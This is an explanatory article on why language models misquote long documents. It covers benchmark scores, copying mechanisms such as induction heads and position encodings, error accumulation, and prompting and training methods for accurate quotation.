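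An output without the random string scores zero. Otherwise, a program compares the output with the original using the same 2M/T ratio as *OpenNovelty*, but counting characters instead of tokens. The result is an average similarity, usually given as a percentage.

The task tests near-duplicates directly, since the hard version contains eight replies to the same request. In September 2025, the best score in Mai and Attia's comparison was 25.6%, on inputs of up to about 128,000 words. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) collected scores on the eight-reply version in March 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a model released that September, has newer ones:

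| Model | 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | 512,000 to 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 24.5% (at 1 million) |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 76% (at 1 million) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 96.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol lost almost 18 points between the two ranges, while GPT-6 Astra lost fewer than four. Within about six months, OpenAI's score on the longest inputs rose from 36.6% in early 2026 to 96.3% with its best model by the autumn.

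The scores don't show how many outputs were exact. An average of 96.3% could mean that about one output in 27 was completely wrong, or that every output had a few wrong characters. By the same formula, the pump sentence without "not" would score 98%. Even a score of 100.0% doesn't rule out small errors, because one wrong digit in a 3,000-character passage gives 99.97%, which rounds up.

MRCR also differs from ordinary quotation. It could be harder because the model has to count replies to find the sixth, whereas a lawyer asks for a clause by its subject or number. A model that miscounts and returns the fifth reply word for word gets a low score. MRCR could be easier because each reply has a clear beginning and end, while a clause in a contract may not.

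### A missing quotation from a whole book

Thai and Iyyer (2025), in *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models*, gave models the full text of a literary work and a passage of criticism with a quotation removed, then asked them to supply the missing quotation. The examples come from *RELIC* (2022), a collection of literary criticism. Its quotations mostly serve as evidence for a claim, as they do in a contract analysis, and 151 of a sample of 200 had that purpose.

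Thai and Iyyer gave models a complete work and asked them to supply the quotation missing from a critic's discussion of it. On 292 examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for human experts and 29.1% for the best open-weight model. Most of the difficulty lies in working out which line the critic had in mind. A model that copied the wrong line perfectly would still be wrong, so the 37.5% failure rate is not a misquotation rate. Thai and Iyyer also report that even the strongest models had trouble with "overgeneration", presumably writing more than the missing quotation. Because every question included the complete work, the results can't show whether a shorter text would have helped.

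Memorization may have raised the scores. Training data probably includes famous novels such as *The Great Gatsby* and criticism that quotes them, so a model might recall the line critics usually cite without finding it in the text provided. Running the same questions without the book would show how much memorization contributes.

Another safeguard is to alter the text. One test that Mai and Attia used replaces characters' names in novels, so that Mrs Ramsay in Virginia Woolf's *To the Lighthouse* becomes Mrs Bronwyn. A model quoting from memory would probably write "Ramsay". The same method works for technical documents. A model may remember an older edition of a public standard, and changing "3.5 bar" to "3.7 bar" in a test copy would show whether it is quoting from the page or from memory. A model is unlikely to have seen a private contract before, so good results on famous books may not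 carry over.

### How much of the effect is measured

MRCR provides the only direct evidence here that models reproduce text less accurately as inputs grow, but it doesn't separate errors in finding the passage from errors in copying it. The other studies measure whether a model finds facts, cites the right place or admits that an answer is missing. A model that does these things worse in a long document will probably also choose worse quotations, but these studies don't show that more of its quotations will contain wrong words.

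To test the effect of length directly, researchers could ask a model to quote the same clauses from a contract padded to several lengths, using unrelated text in some versions and similar clauses in others. They could also vary the distance between the clauses and the question. They would score each quotation separately on whether the model found the right clause and whether it copied the clause exactly.

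Until someone runs such a test, the effect on a particular document has to be estimated from the model and the amount of text. A 200-page contract of 100,000 words is roughly 130,000 tokens, which is about where the open-weight models in Roig's study began to get much worse. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect MRCR range begins at about twice that length. Length alone is therefore unlikely to explain a bad quotation from a single contract by a model of that quality. It is a plausible cause with a small or older model, and a simple check is to repeat the question with only the relevant sections in the context window.

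## How models copy text, and why copies drift

A model that has found the right passage still has to reproduce it token by token. Current models do this very well with ordinary prose but much less well with repetitive text, largely because of how they copy.

### Copying by matching

A model has many attention units, called heads, arranged in layers. Each head draws on different earlier tokens, and heads in later layers can use information that earlier layers have attached to those tokens. Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Born a Transformer*, describe how two heads together can copy text. Suppose a model is quoting the pump sentence and has just written "falls below":

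1. A head in an early layer has attached to each token of the manual a record of the token before it. The "3" in "3.5 bar" carries the record "below".
2. An induction head, in a later layer, gives most of its attention to tokens whose record matches the token the model has just written.
3. This leads to "3". The head raises the score of that token, and the model writes it.

The model copies the decimal point after "3" by the same steps, but matching only the point is not enough to determine the next digit. The sentence also contains "7.2", so the next token could be "5" or "2", and choosing "2" would give "3.2 bar". Matching the last two tokens, "3" and the point, leads to "5".

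Veitsman and colleagues also found that disabling the induction heads ruined forward copying, while disabling a different set of heads, which help copy text backwards, had almost no effect on it.

Clauses that share wording require a longer match. Suppose a contract contains these two:

> 8.1 Either party may terminate this agreement on 30 days' notice if the other party fails to pay an invoice.

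> 8.2 Either party may terminate this agreement on 10 days' notice if the other party becomes insolvent.

A model quoting clause 8.1 can slip into clause 8.2 after the word "on", because the two clauses are identical up to that point. If it writes "10", the text it has written now matches clause 8.2, and it continues from there, producing an exact copy of the wrong clause. Searching the whole contract for the quote would find a match, so the search wouldn't reveal the error.

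The model can also copy "30" correctly and make a mistake later. The six words "days' notice if the other party" appear in both clauses, so a model that matches only those words could continue from either clause and may finish with "becomes insolvent". The resulting quotation appears nowhere in the contract and triples the notice period for insolvency.

A model usually has other clues, such as the clause number it has just written or the subject of the question. Errors become likely when those clues are weak and there are many competing matches.

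### Strings with repeated parts

In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five leading models on two tasks, using text full of competing matches. The models, tested in June 2026, were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus.

In the first task, the model had to return a string of 128 to 4,095 symbols unchanged. Each string contained only two different symbols. Some strings were about 95% "a" and 5% "b". Others came from repeatedly joining two copies of a string with a random symbol between them, so that "0" might become "010" and then "0100010".

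In the other task, which is closer to office work, the model had to convert 200 to 500 comma-separated measurements into a Python list. The measurements came from simulated signals, such as the motion of a pendulum, that repeat every two to ten values.

All five models failed on a substantial share of the inputs, even though these filled only a small part of their context windows. Accuracy fell as the inputs grew, often to well below 50%. One of the five, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had copied almost all the random strings in *When Copying Is Hard*, so meaningless text is not its main obstacle.

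A further experiment varied the amount of repetition while keeping the length at 1,000 symbols. Wen and colleagues took a block of 4, 6, 8 or 10 letters, each "a" or "b", and repeated it to fill the string. They then switched each letter to the other one with a probability p of between 2% and 30%. The chance that a block of m letters survives intact is

(1 − p)^m

About 92% of the blocks survive when they are four letters long and p = 2%, compared with about 35% when they are ten letters long and p = 10%. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus all copied less accurately as more blocks survived, whatever the block length. The most regular strings were the hardest to copy, even though a person could describe one as "abba" 250 times with about twenty exceptions.

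*Copying Under Repetition* (2026) studies the extreme case, a single character repeated many times. According to Kutomanov's *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026), leading models in that study copied random strings almost flawlessly, but on long runs of one character they either failed to stop or stopped too soon. Given 300 identical characters, Qwen3.5 produced 79,984 in one case and 224 in another.

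In their tests, Wen and colleagues set Gemini's reasoning to a low level and turned it off for DeepSeek and Qwen, so those models might do better with more reasoning. Newer models may also do better. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect MRCR scores suggest this, but MRCR's poems and letters contain much less repetition of this kind.

### Why models don't simply count

A program would copy a string by position, reading and writing each symbol in order, so repetition in the string makes no difference. Wen and colleagues argue that models use a mixture of position and matching, and that the way models represent position makes copying by position hard to learn.

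Most current language models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates the vectors that represent each token by angles proportional to the token's position. When attention compares two tokens, only the difference between their angles matters, and that difference depends on how far apart the tokens are. An attention head can therefore easily learn, for example, to attend to the token exactly five places back.

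To copy text, a model must retrieve tokens from varying distances back. If a string has n tokens and c tokens separate it from its copy, each copied token is n + c tokens after its source. With c = 5, the distance is 205 for a 200-token string and 1,005 for a 1,000-token string. In a quotation, the distance depends on where the passage is in the document and where the model begins to quote it.

Wen and colleagues proved that a one-layer model with this kind of position signal can't copy every string of up to five symbols, even when the alphabet has only two symbols. They also proved that two layers are enough to copy much longer strings. Copying by position is therefore possible in principle, but training evidently leads models to a different method.

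A small model was trained on strings of up to 100 symbols to see how it copied them. Some of its attention went to the markers around the string, which would help it keep track of position. Some followed the pattern of an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and attends to the symbol that came next. On one string that the model copied wrongly, the last layer gave high weights to the correct symbols but also, at regular intervals, to wrong ones nearby. Tracking position did not work on strings longer than those in training, and repetition confused the matching.

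2D-RoPE, the proposed remedy, gives each token a row and a column instead of a single position. A line break starts a new row. If the source is on one line and the copy is on the next, each copied token is in the same column as its source token, or a fixed number of columns away, however long the string is. The table compares two 1.4-billion-parameter models that differ only in how they encode position. Both were trained further to copy unbalanced strings of up to about 1,000 tokens.

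| String length (tokens) | Unbalanced strings, RoPE | Unbalanced strings, 2D-RoPE | Strings built by doubling, RoPE | Strings built by doubling, 2D-RoPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.6% | 100.0% | 21.6% | 100.0% |
| 2,000 | 26.8% | 100.0% | 8.7% | 98.1% |
| 4,000 | 0.0% | 92.0% | 0.0% | 92.6% |
| 8,000 | 0.0% | 61.8% | 0.0% | 87.3% |

The change did not harm general ability at this size. The 2D-RoPE model averaged 46.8% on a set of common-sense tests, compared with 45.9% for the RoPE model.

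These results support the explanation, since changing only the position method removed most of the failures. They don't yet solve misquotation, because a model that quotes half a sentence from the middle of a paragraph won't necessarily begin in the matching column, and a quoted clause may run over several lines. Wen and colleagues also developed a version that learns where rows should begin, but they tested it on copying whole strings.

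*Copying Under Repetition* encodes position differently, recording each token's distance from a marker as its remainders after division by several primes. The product of the primes is 5,005, so the remainders repeat every 5,005 tokens. Small models trained this way copied almost perfectly up to 5,000 symbols, 2.5 times the length of their longest training string. On random and moderately repetitive strings, their accuracy collapsed just beyond 5,005 symbols, as expected.

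### Why ordinary prose is easier

Matching works well when a short run of words occurs only once in a document. In a binary string of 4,000 symbols, each of the 1,024 possible ten-symbol runs occurs about four times on average. In English prose, even five consecutive words rarely recur unless the writer is repeating a set phrase.

The results in *Born a Transformer* fit this account. Veitsman and colleagues tested four open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. The models copied spans from recent scientific papers perfectly, but made mistakes when copying paragraphs of about 500 tokens of shuffled Lorem Ipsum, a mock Latin filler text.

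The researchers aligned each copy with its original and noted the last correct token before each error. They called a token ambiguous if different tokens followed it at different places in the paragraph. Nearly all the errors began after an ambiguous token. Some errors were brief, but in others the model inserted text and never returned to the original.

This is good evidence about where copies go wrong, but not about how often, because the researchers excluded copies whose length differed greatly from the original's and did not set out to measure exact accuracy. The pattern would also be weaker evidence if most tokens in the paragraphs were ambiguous, which is possible because Lorem Ipsum has a small vocabulary.

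Further training doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Veitsman and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2, an older model, to copy strings of up to 100 tokens and tested it on strings up to twice as long. It copied perfectly when no tokens were repeated but made errors when some were. Wen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on their copying task, and it still failed.

### Technical passages at risk

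Contracts, standards and manuals contain more repetition than scientific prose. The tests suggest which parts of them a model is most likely to miscopy:

| Passage | What repeats | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Boilerplate | Clauses with the same opening or the same middle | The copy continues from another clause |
| Tables | Rows that differ in one cell, or columns with recurring values | A value from the wrong row, or a missing or extra row |
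| Lists | Items that begin with the same words | The copy skips or repeats an item |
| Identifiers | Shared prefixes, or runs of one character | A wrong, missing or extra character |

These are inferences, because the researchers used artificial strings, not contracts. Length also matters. The open models in *Born a Transformer* copied strings of up to 50 symbols almost perfectly, even when symbols recurred. A single part number should therefore be easy to copy unless the document contains others like it, but a table of 300 part numbers is much harder.

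Copying is also harder when a model must change the order of a list. Veitsman and colleagues gave models a software project's change history, in which a long code identifies each change. The Llama models copied the codes almost perfectly in the original order but less accurately in reverse. A user who wants a contract's amendments in reverse order would do better to reverse them with ordinary software.

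### How small error rates add up

If a model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance of copying a span of n tokens perfectly is

p^n

At 99.9% accuracy per token, the chance of copying 300 tokens exactly, roughly a long contract clause, is 0.999^300, or about 74%. The pump sentence has about 25 tokens, and a contract schedule may easily have 3,000.

| Accuracy per token | 25 tokens | 300 tokens | 3,000 tokens |
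|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 97.5% | 74.1% | 5.0% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 97.0% | 74.1% |
| 99.999% | 99.98% | 99.7% | 97.0% |

To have a 99% chance of copying a 300-token clause perfectly, a model must average no more than about one error per 30,000 tokens. A model can therefore seem almost error-free on short quotations and still make mistakes in many long ones.

The formula treats all tokens as equally difficult to copy, but some are harder than others. *When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang et al.) found that errors cluster where the model only narrowly prefers one token to another. Multiplying together each token's own probability of being copied correctly gives a more accurate estimate. Suppose a 300-token clause has 297 tokens that the model never gets wrong and three places where it could slip into a similar clause, each with a 5% risk. The chance of a perfect copy is 0.95^3, or about 86%. Adding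 another 300 tokens of distinctive wording would not lower that figure, but adding three more places with the same risk would lower it to about 74%.

The formula also holds only if a model copies the last token as reliably as the first. Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*. They asked eleven open models to write Python code containing every number exactly from lists of 100, 300 and 500 numbers, each about 28 digits long. With 100 numbers, 909 of 2,200 runs were perfect, but no runs were perfect with 300 or 500.

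The best model, gpt-oss-120b, copied lists of 100 numbers in about 200 runs without an error, for a total of about 20,000 numbers. By the 3/n rule, its error rate per number should be below 0.015%. At that rate, it should copy a list of 300 numbers perfectly at least 95% of the time, but it never did. Haque and colleagues conclude that accuracy per number falls as the list grows.

A cap on output length could also explain the missing numbers. The best runs contained 269 of the 300 numbers and 271 of the 500, and such similar totals suggest a limit. Haque and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but did not have the output lengths to test it. A cap would make a perfect list of 300 impossible, however well the model copied, but it would not so easily explain why 45% of the runs with 300 numbers contained none of them.

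*LongProc* (Ye, Yin and colleagues, 2025) has a cleaner test. In one task, the model reads a list of connections between cities, where each city has exactly one onward connection, and writes out the route from one city to another. The researchers divided the correct answer into four parts and gave the model the correct version of all earlier parts before scoring each one, so mistakes in earlier parts couldn't cause later ones. Models still did worse on the later parts, both in this task and in one about tracking what people in a story know.

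The same benchmark has a task closer to quotation, in which the model copies details from a web page into a table. GPT-4o scored 87.0 when the table had about 500 tokens, 76.4 at 1,300 and 65.5 at 3,700. The web pages also grew, from 12,000 to 38,000 tokens, so longer output may not be the only cause of the decline. These models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models perform.

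In newer work, Kutomanov tested seven models, most of them small. Each model rewrote a text of random, unrelated words while replacing certain words according to a list of rules. A program then aligned each answer with the correct text to distinguish cases where the model lost its place from cases where it wrote a wrong word. All seven models lost their place more often toward the end of an answer. GPT-4o mini most often did so by cutting the text short or skipping ahead, and less often by returning to earlier lines or repeating a line hundreds of times.

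This decline should be small for most quotations. Kutomanov estimates that six of the models would have to write between about 9,000 and 84,000 words before half of the text was out of place, although most of these figures exceed the lengths he tested. The formula is therefore a reasonable guide for a clause of 300 tokens, but the true chance of a perfect copy is probably lower than it predicts for a schedule that runs to many pages.

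### When familiar wording replaces the source's

Matching makes the source's next token more likely, but training makes the model expect whatever usually comes next in similar text. When the source is unusual, these can be different tokens. The model might then correct a misspelled company name, replace an unusual version of a well-known text with the familiar one, or smooth an awkward sentence. The evidence is stronger for some of these errors than for others.

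Direct evidence that models correct spelling when they copy exists only for text in images, and comes mainly from the scrambled-word test by Lee and colleagues. A model that reads text directly does not have to recognize the letters, so it may correct spelling less often.

Models do smooth the phrasing of text they quote, as some of Copilot's interview quotations showed. Haque and colleagues suggest this may happen because training models to be helpful and concise encourages them to restructure text instead of repeating it, but they did not test this explanation.

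Models show a related habit when repairing code. In a study by Zhu and colleagues, which Kutomanov cites, they changed more of the faulty code than the repair required. GPT-5.5 fixed 82.3% of the programs but made over four times as many unnecessary changes as Claude Opus 4.7. Unlike quoting, though, repairing code involves making some changes.

Models may replace a text with a familiar version, but this is still a conjecture. If a new edition of a public standard changes one "should" to "shall", a model that has memorized the old edition might write "should" when quoting the new one. These studies don't measure how often that happens, but a test with the altered copy described earlier would measure it directly.

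Instructions can also affect words they don't concern. In Kutomanov's test, GPT-4o mini wrongly applied a replacement rule to 0.66% of the words it should have left alone. That is about one word in 150, enough to put an error in a long clause. Someone who asks for a clause with the parties' names replaced should therefore check the rest of the wording too.

None of these tendencies kept the best models in the clinical study from quoting short passages accurately.

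### Copying a document many times

Errors can also accumulate across tasks when a model edits a document, saves it and later edits the new version. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured this in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* with DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that covers 52 fields of work, from accounting to music notation, and uses real documents of a few thousand tokens.

Each test is an edit followed by its reversal. In one example, the model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file sorted by date. A perfect model would end with the original ledger. The researchers ran ten round trips in a row, or 20 interactions, and compared the result with the original after each round trip.

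| Model | Content preserved after 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |

On average, these three models lost about 25% of the content, and the 19 models in the study lost about half. The exception was Python code, which 17 of the 19 models preserved almost completely. Giving models basic tools for editing files and running code did not help, and GPT-5.4 finished at 68.3% with them and 71.5% without them.

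The losses grew more slowly than the accumulation formula implies. If every round trip had preserved 96.8%, as the first did, Gemini 3.1 Pro would have finished with 0.968^10, or about 72%, instead of 80.9%. Differences between fields explain at least part of this. A document that stays intact through all ten round trips keeps the average up while others deteriorate.

The 25% is not a misquotation rate, because Laban and colleagues scored content rather than wording. They wrote a separate scoring program for each field, which ignores changes in wording that don't affect the content. In a recipe, changing "200 g" of butter to "0.2 kg" doesn't lower the score, while changing it to "800 g" lowers it a lot. A strict comparison of wording could therefore show more changes. But splitting and merging a ledger is much harder than copying a sentence from it, so copying could produce fewer errors.

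After the paper attracted attention, Microsoft published a clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It describes the benchmark as a stress test of long chains of edits with little human checking, not as a measure of a model's overall ability or of users' results. It puts the loss for strong models at roughly 19% to 34%, which matches the paper's five best models, and at under 1% for Python.

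Microsoft adds that commercial systems can reduce such losses by checking the work at each stage and using domain-specific tools. That is plausible, but the note includes no measurements of how much these steps help. Until such measurements exist, anyone quoting from a contract that a model has edited several times should compare the quotation with the signed original, because searching the latest version would only confirm that the words are in the edited text.

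## Prompting and training models to quote

Users can change a model's instructions but not how it copies text. Developers can also train a model to quote, which takes thousands of examples and access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior.

### Four instructions and the reasons for them

Four instructions are worth trying with a long document: quote before analyzing, attach a quotation to every claim, keep quotations short, and say so if the document contains nothing relevant.

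Quoting first may help because a model writes from left to right, so a conclusion written after the quoted rule can follow from it. A model that has already written that the operator may restart the pump at any pressure will tend to produce words that fit that conclusion. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models*, tested the order by training one version of Llama 2 7B, a small open model, to write an answer with citations directly and another to copy out supporting passages before answering. Quoting first raised the citation score, which measures whether the cited documents support the answer, from 41.2 to 46.2 on one set of questions and by less than two points on two others.

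Reasoning before quoting can also make copying less accurate. In *RecaLLM*, Whitecross and Rahimi (2026) gave small open models a long list of numbered entries, each with a random ten-character value. When the prompt gave the entry's number, Llama 3.1 8B returned the right value 80.6% of the time on inputs of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. When the model first had to solve a math problem to find the number, its accuracy fell to 27.1%.

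To find the cause, the researchers took cases where the model had solved the problem correctly and stopped it as it began to look up the value. They then supplied the entry's number exactly as it appears in the list, so the model only had to copy what came next. It still got only 40.7% of the values right. Whitecross and Rahimi suspect that the text a model writes while reasoning distracts it from the source.

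Large models seem much less vulnerable. In the clinical study by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash reasoned at a high setting before answering, and every quotation in their main runs passed the check. The prompt told them to write each claim before its quotation, so good models don't need to quote first to copy accurately. Quoting first shouldn't be a rigid rule, because a model may need another passage, such as a definition, partway through the analysis.

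Requiring a quotation for every claim lets readers check each claim separately and see which ones lack evidence. One quotation should be the minimum, because some claims need more. For example, a claim about when the operator may restart the pump needs quotations of both the pressure rule and what section 7.2 allows. GPT-5.4 averaged 1.74 accurate quotations per claim, counting only claims that had at least one.

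Short quotations give a model fewer tokens to get wrong, but they are more likely to leave out a condition.

A model that must quote for every claim needs permission to report that it found nothing, because otherwise it has no acceptable answer when the document doesn't contain one. The clinical prompt supplies a sentence for this purpose: "I couldn't find guidance on this in the loaded guidelines." But every question in the study had an answer in the guidelines, so the results don't show whether the permission kept the model from making things up. The permission may also make a model miss facts that are in the text, as a similar instruction did with GPT-5 mini in the test with Balzac's novels.

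### Asking for passages that cover the whole claim

Zhang and colleagues tested one change to their prompt. They originally asked for "a SHORT verbatim passage copied from the section text". In the new version, they dropped the word "short" and asked for a passage "that supports EVERY point the claim makes".

Among claims with at least one accurate quotation, the share fully supported by the quotations rose for every model, by 11.3 percentage points on average. Most models still copied the longer quotations accurately. The table uses a stricter measure, the share of all claims that are fully supported by accurate quotations.

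| Model | Short passage (average of three runs) | Passage that supports every point (one run) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 79.9% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4% | 88.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 75.0% | 82.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70.7% | 82.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.2% | 54.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.8% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 13.0% | 8.3% |

Zhang and colleagues compare the new prompt only with the first run of the old one, which gives Claude Opus 5 a gain of 16.9 points. The model scored 37.1% in that run, its lowest with the old prompt, and 43.4% and 43.2% in the next two. Against the average of the three runs, the gain is 12.8 points. Across all fourteen models, the same correction reduces the average gain from 9.1 points to 7.4, which is still a good improvement for a one-line change to the prompt.

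GPT-4.1 mini was the only model that got worse with the new prompt. It attached quotations to 36.3% of its claims, down from 49.6%, and a smaller share of those claims had an accurate quotation. An instruction that helps a stronger model may be too demanding for a weaker one.

### How a quotation requirement changes the answer

In *Show Your Work*, Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues (2026) tested whether having to quote changes how models classify documents. It appeared as a medRxiv preprint in March and in the journal Cureus in May. The researchers gave three models the titles and abstracts of 200 cancer trials and asked which patients each trial admitted. The possible labels were localized disease, metastatic disease (cancer that has spread), both, neither, and "unclear".

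In one condition, the models gave only a label. In the other, they also gave a supporting quotation, unless the label was "unclear". Software accepted the quotation only if it appeared in the abstract as one unbroken passage, ignoring differences in spacing. Each model labeled every abstract three times in each condition.

| Measure | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
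| Accuracy, label only | 78.5% | 93.0% | 78.5% |
| Accuracy, label and quotation | 77.5% | 91.0% | 72.5% |
| "Unclear", label only | 13.8% | 0.2% | 3.8% |
| "Unclear", label and quotation | 15.7% | 2.2% | 5.5% |
| Agreement between runs, label only (1 is perfect) | 0.969 | 0.891 | 0.905 |
| Agreement between runs, label and quotation | 0.967 | 0.829 | 0.928 |
| Runs with a valid quotation | 83.3% | 91.2% | 91.2% |
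| Word overlap between quotations from different runs (1 is perfect) | 0.896 | 0.664 | 0.897 |

The rates of valid quotations are lower than those in the clinical study, but they count every run, including those in which a model answered "unclear" and had nothing to quote. Of the quotations the models gave, 98.8% were valid for GPT-5.2, 97.2% for Gemini 3 Flash and 96.5% for Claude Opus 4.5.

Claude Opus 4.5 labeled 12 fewer trials correctly when it had to quote. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time, according to a paired test, which considers only the trials where the two conditions gave different results. The smaller declines for the other two models could easily be due to chance.

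Requiring one unbroken passage may explain part of the decline. An abstract can mention localized disease in one sentence and metastatic disease in another, so the label "both" may need two quotations. All three models made most of their errors on trials that admitted both groups, usually by labeling those trials "metastatic". Windisch and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may have hurt some models, but they did not test a version that allowed several passages. Some abstracts also omit information that the annotators found in the full article, so a "wrong" label can be a fair reading of the abstract.

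Across repeated runs of the same analysis, Gemini 3 Flash often gave the same label but supported it with different quotations.

The researchers also had models judge whether each quotation justified its label. The judge accepted between 48.0% and 78.8% of the quotations, depending on the pair of models. Keeping only the accepted labels raised Claude Opus 4.5's F1 score, averaged over the four definite labels, from 0.777 to between 0.856 and 0.917. This discarded about 27% to 33% of the model's labels, which a person would then have to review.

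An abstract has only a few hundred words, so a model has little text to search and few similar passages to confuse. These results are weak evidence of how accurately models quote from a 200-page contract. All three models date from late 2025.

People can use the same kind of paired test to compare two prompts on their own documents. They would run both prompts on the same questions, including some the document doesn't answer, and count the questions on which the results differ. If the new prompt corrects three errors and introduces none, chance would produce a result that one-sided a quarter of the time. With six corrections and no new errors, it would do so about 3% of the time.

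### GopherCite and the reward for support

Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, trained an early quoting system called GopherCite. Built at DeepMind on a model with 280 billion parameters, it searches Google, reads the pages it finds and answers with a claim and a quotation. Training had four steps:

1. The researchers showed the original model a few examples and had it write tens of thousands of answers with quotations. Human raters selected those in which the answer was plausible and the quotation supported it, which left about 5,000.
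2. They fine-tuned the model briefly on this selection. About 75% of its quotations on new questions were then exact.
3. Raters compared 33,242 pairs of answers. A smaller model, called a reward model, learned from these ratings to predict which answer people would prefer.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusted the large model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

GopherCite's reward model receives the question, the answer and the quotation, but not the source document. It can favor a quotation that supports the answer but cannot penalize an inaccurate one, so an invented quotation that fits the claim would score well. GopherCite therefore used constrained decoding to make its quotations exact.

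On 115 factual questions, raters judged 50.4% of the fine-tuned model's answers both plausible and supported. The rate rose to 80.0% when the system wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward, close to the 83.5% for answers and evidence chosen by people. On 121 questions that needed an explanation, reinforcement learning and choosing among 16 answers raised the rate from 36.4% to 66.9%. When the system declined to answer the third of questions with the lowest rewards, the rates rose to about 90% on the factual questions and 80% on those that needed an explanation.

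Constrained decoding without this training made the original model's quotations exact, but raters accepted only 20.7% of its answers to the explanation questions.

### FRONT and the limits of its training data

Huang and colleagues' quotes-first training is part of FRONT, a method they built with little human labor. ChatGPT answered questions from Google users, citing five retrieved documents for each. A filter removed answers their sources did not support, leaving nearly 8,000. ChatGPT then extracted the supporting passages, and Llama 2 learned to write those passages followed by the answer.

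A further stage used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of outputs, one preferred (w) and one rejected (l). Training reduces this quantity:

−log σ( β × [ log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l)) ] )

Here π is the probability the model gives an output, π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage, β is a constant, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The quantity falls as the preferred output becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

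In FRONT, both outputs in a pair begin with the same quotations, followed by a good answer in one and a weaker model's answer in the other. The probability of an output is the probability of its quotations multiplied by the probability of the answer given those quotations. The quotations therefore add the same amount to both log probabilities, and this amount cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Training on these pairs teaches the model to write answers that agree with its quotations, but it doesn't directly teach more accurate copying. This stage raised the citation score from 46.2 to 56.9 on the set of questions where quoting first had helped most.

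Annotators also checked whether the quotations came from the documents they were attributed to. They judged 94%, 92% and 86% of the quotations authentic on three sets of 50 questions. The passages that ChatGPT had extracted for training scored 93%, so the model was trained partly on misquotations and ended up about as accurate as ChatGPT. A simple text search could have removed the misquotations before training. The true rates of exact quotation may be lower, because annotators can miss a changed word.

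### Quoting from memory is a different task

*Verifiable by Design* (Zhang, Marone and colleagues, 2024) applied the same preference formula to quoting itself. Its method, Quote-Tuning, trains a model to quote from memory, with no document in the prompt. The model writes several answers to a question, and a program uses QUIP-Score to measure each answer's overlap with a corpus, here Wikipedia. An answer with a high score becomes the preferred output, and one of similar length with a lower score becomes the rejected output. Without the length condition, the model learned to write shorter answers.

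Training raised Llama 2 7B's score from 25.7% to 59.2% when the model continued the opening of a Wikipedia article. On questions, training worked far better than prompting. It raised the chat version's score from 34.9% to 54.5%, while an instruction to use only information attributable to Wikipedia achieved 36.2%.

These scores don't measure how often quotations are accurate, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method scores many short matches as highly as a few long ones. The model also doesn't mark which words it took from Wikipedia.

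The 130% figure gives no reason to expect better quotations from an uploaded file. A model can quote from memory only passages it saw in training, but when it quotes a supplied document, it must follow the text even where it remembers different wording. Rewarding familiar wording could even make a model more likely to replace a revised clause with an older version it remembers, although the Quote-Tuning experiments did not test this.

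### Recalling the source during reasoning

In April 2026, Whitecross and Rahimi published a remedy for the copying errors that models make after reasoning. Their RecaLLM models can pause their reasoning, copy a passage from the input, and then continue with that passage nearby in the context. Constrained decoding keeps the copy exact.

The models first learned the format from 1,600 examples. To make them, the researchers collected correct solutions from six other models and had GPT-5.2 rewrite them so that each reference to the source became an exact copy. Reinforcement learning on 20,000 tasks followed. For each task, the model wrote 16 attempts, and training favored those with the highest reward:

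R = 0.2F + 0.4 × (A + E)/2 + 0.4 × [ √((A + 0.01)(E + 0.01)) − 0.01 ]

F is the score for correct format, A for the answer and E for the evidence, each from 0 to 1. E measures how much the copied passages overlap with those known to contain the answer, with deductions for copying too often or in tiny pieces. If the format is correct, a right answer with no relevant evidence earns 0.44, while a half-right answer with half the evidence earns 0.60. The half-right answer earns more because the square root stays small unless A and E are both reasonably high.

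The table shows results on two collections of long-document tests. RULER uses artificial tasks, and HELMET includes more realistic ones.

| Test | Qwen2.5 7B | With RecaLLM | Llama 3.1 8B | With RecaLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER, average | 81.8 | 92.8 | 80.9 | 87.7 |
| RULER, 128,000 tokens | 66.8 | 82.9 | 42.2 | 66.4 |
| HELMET, average | 37.4 | 53.5 | 35.7 | 53.4 |
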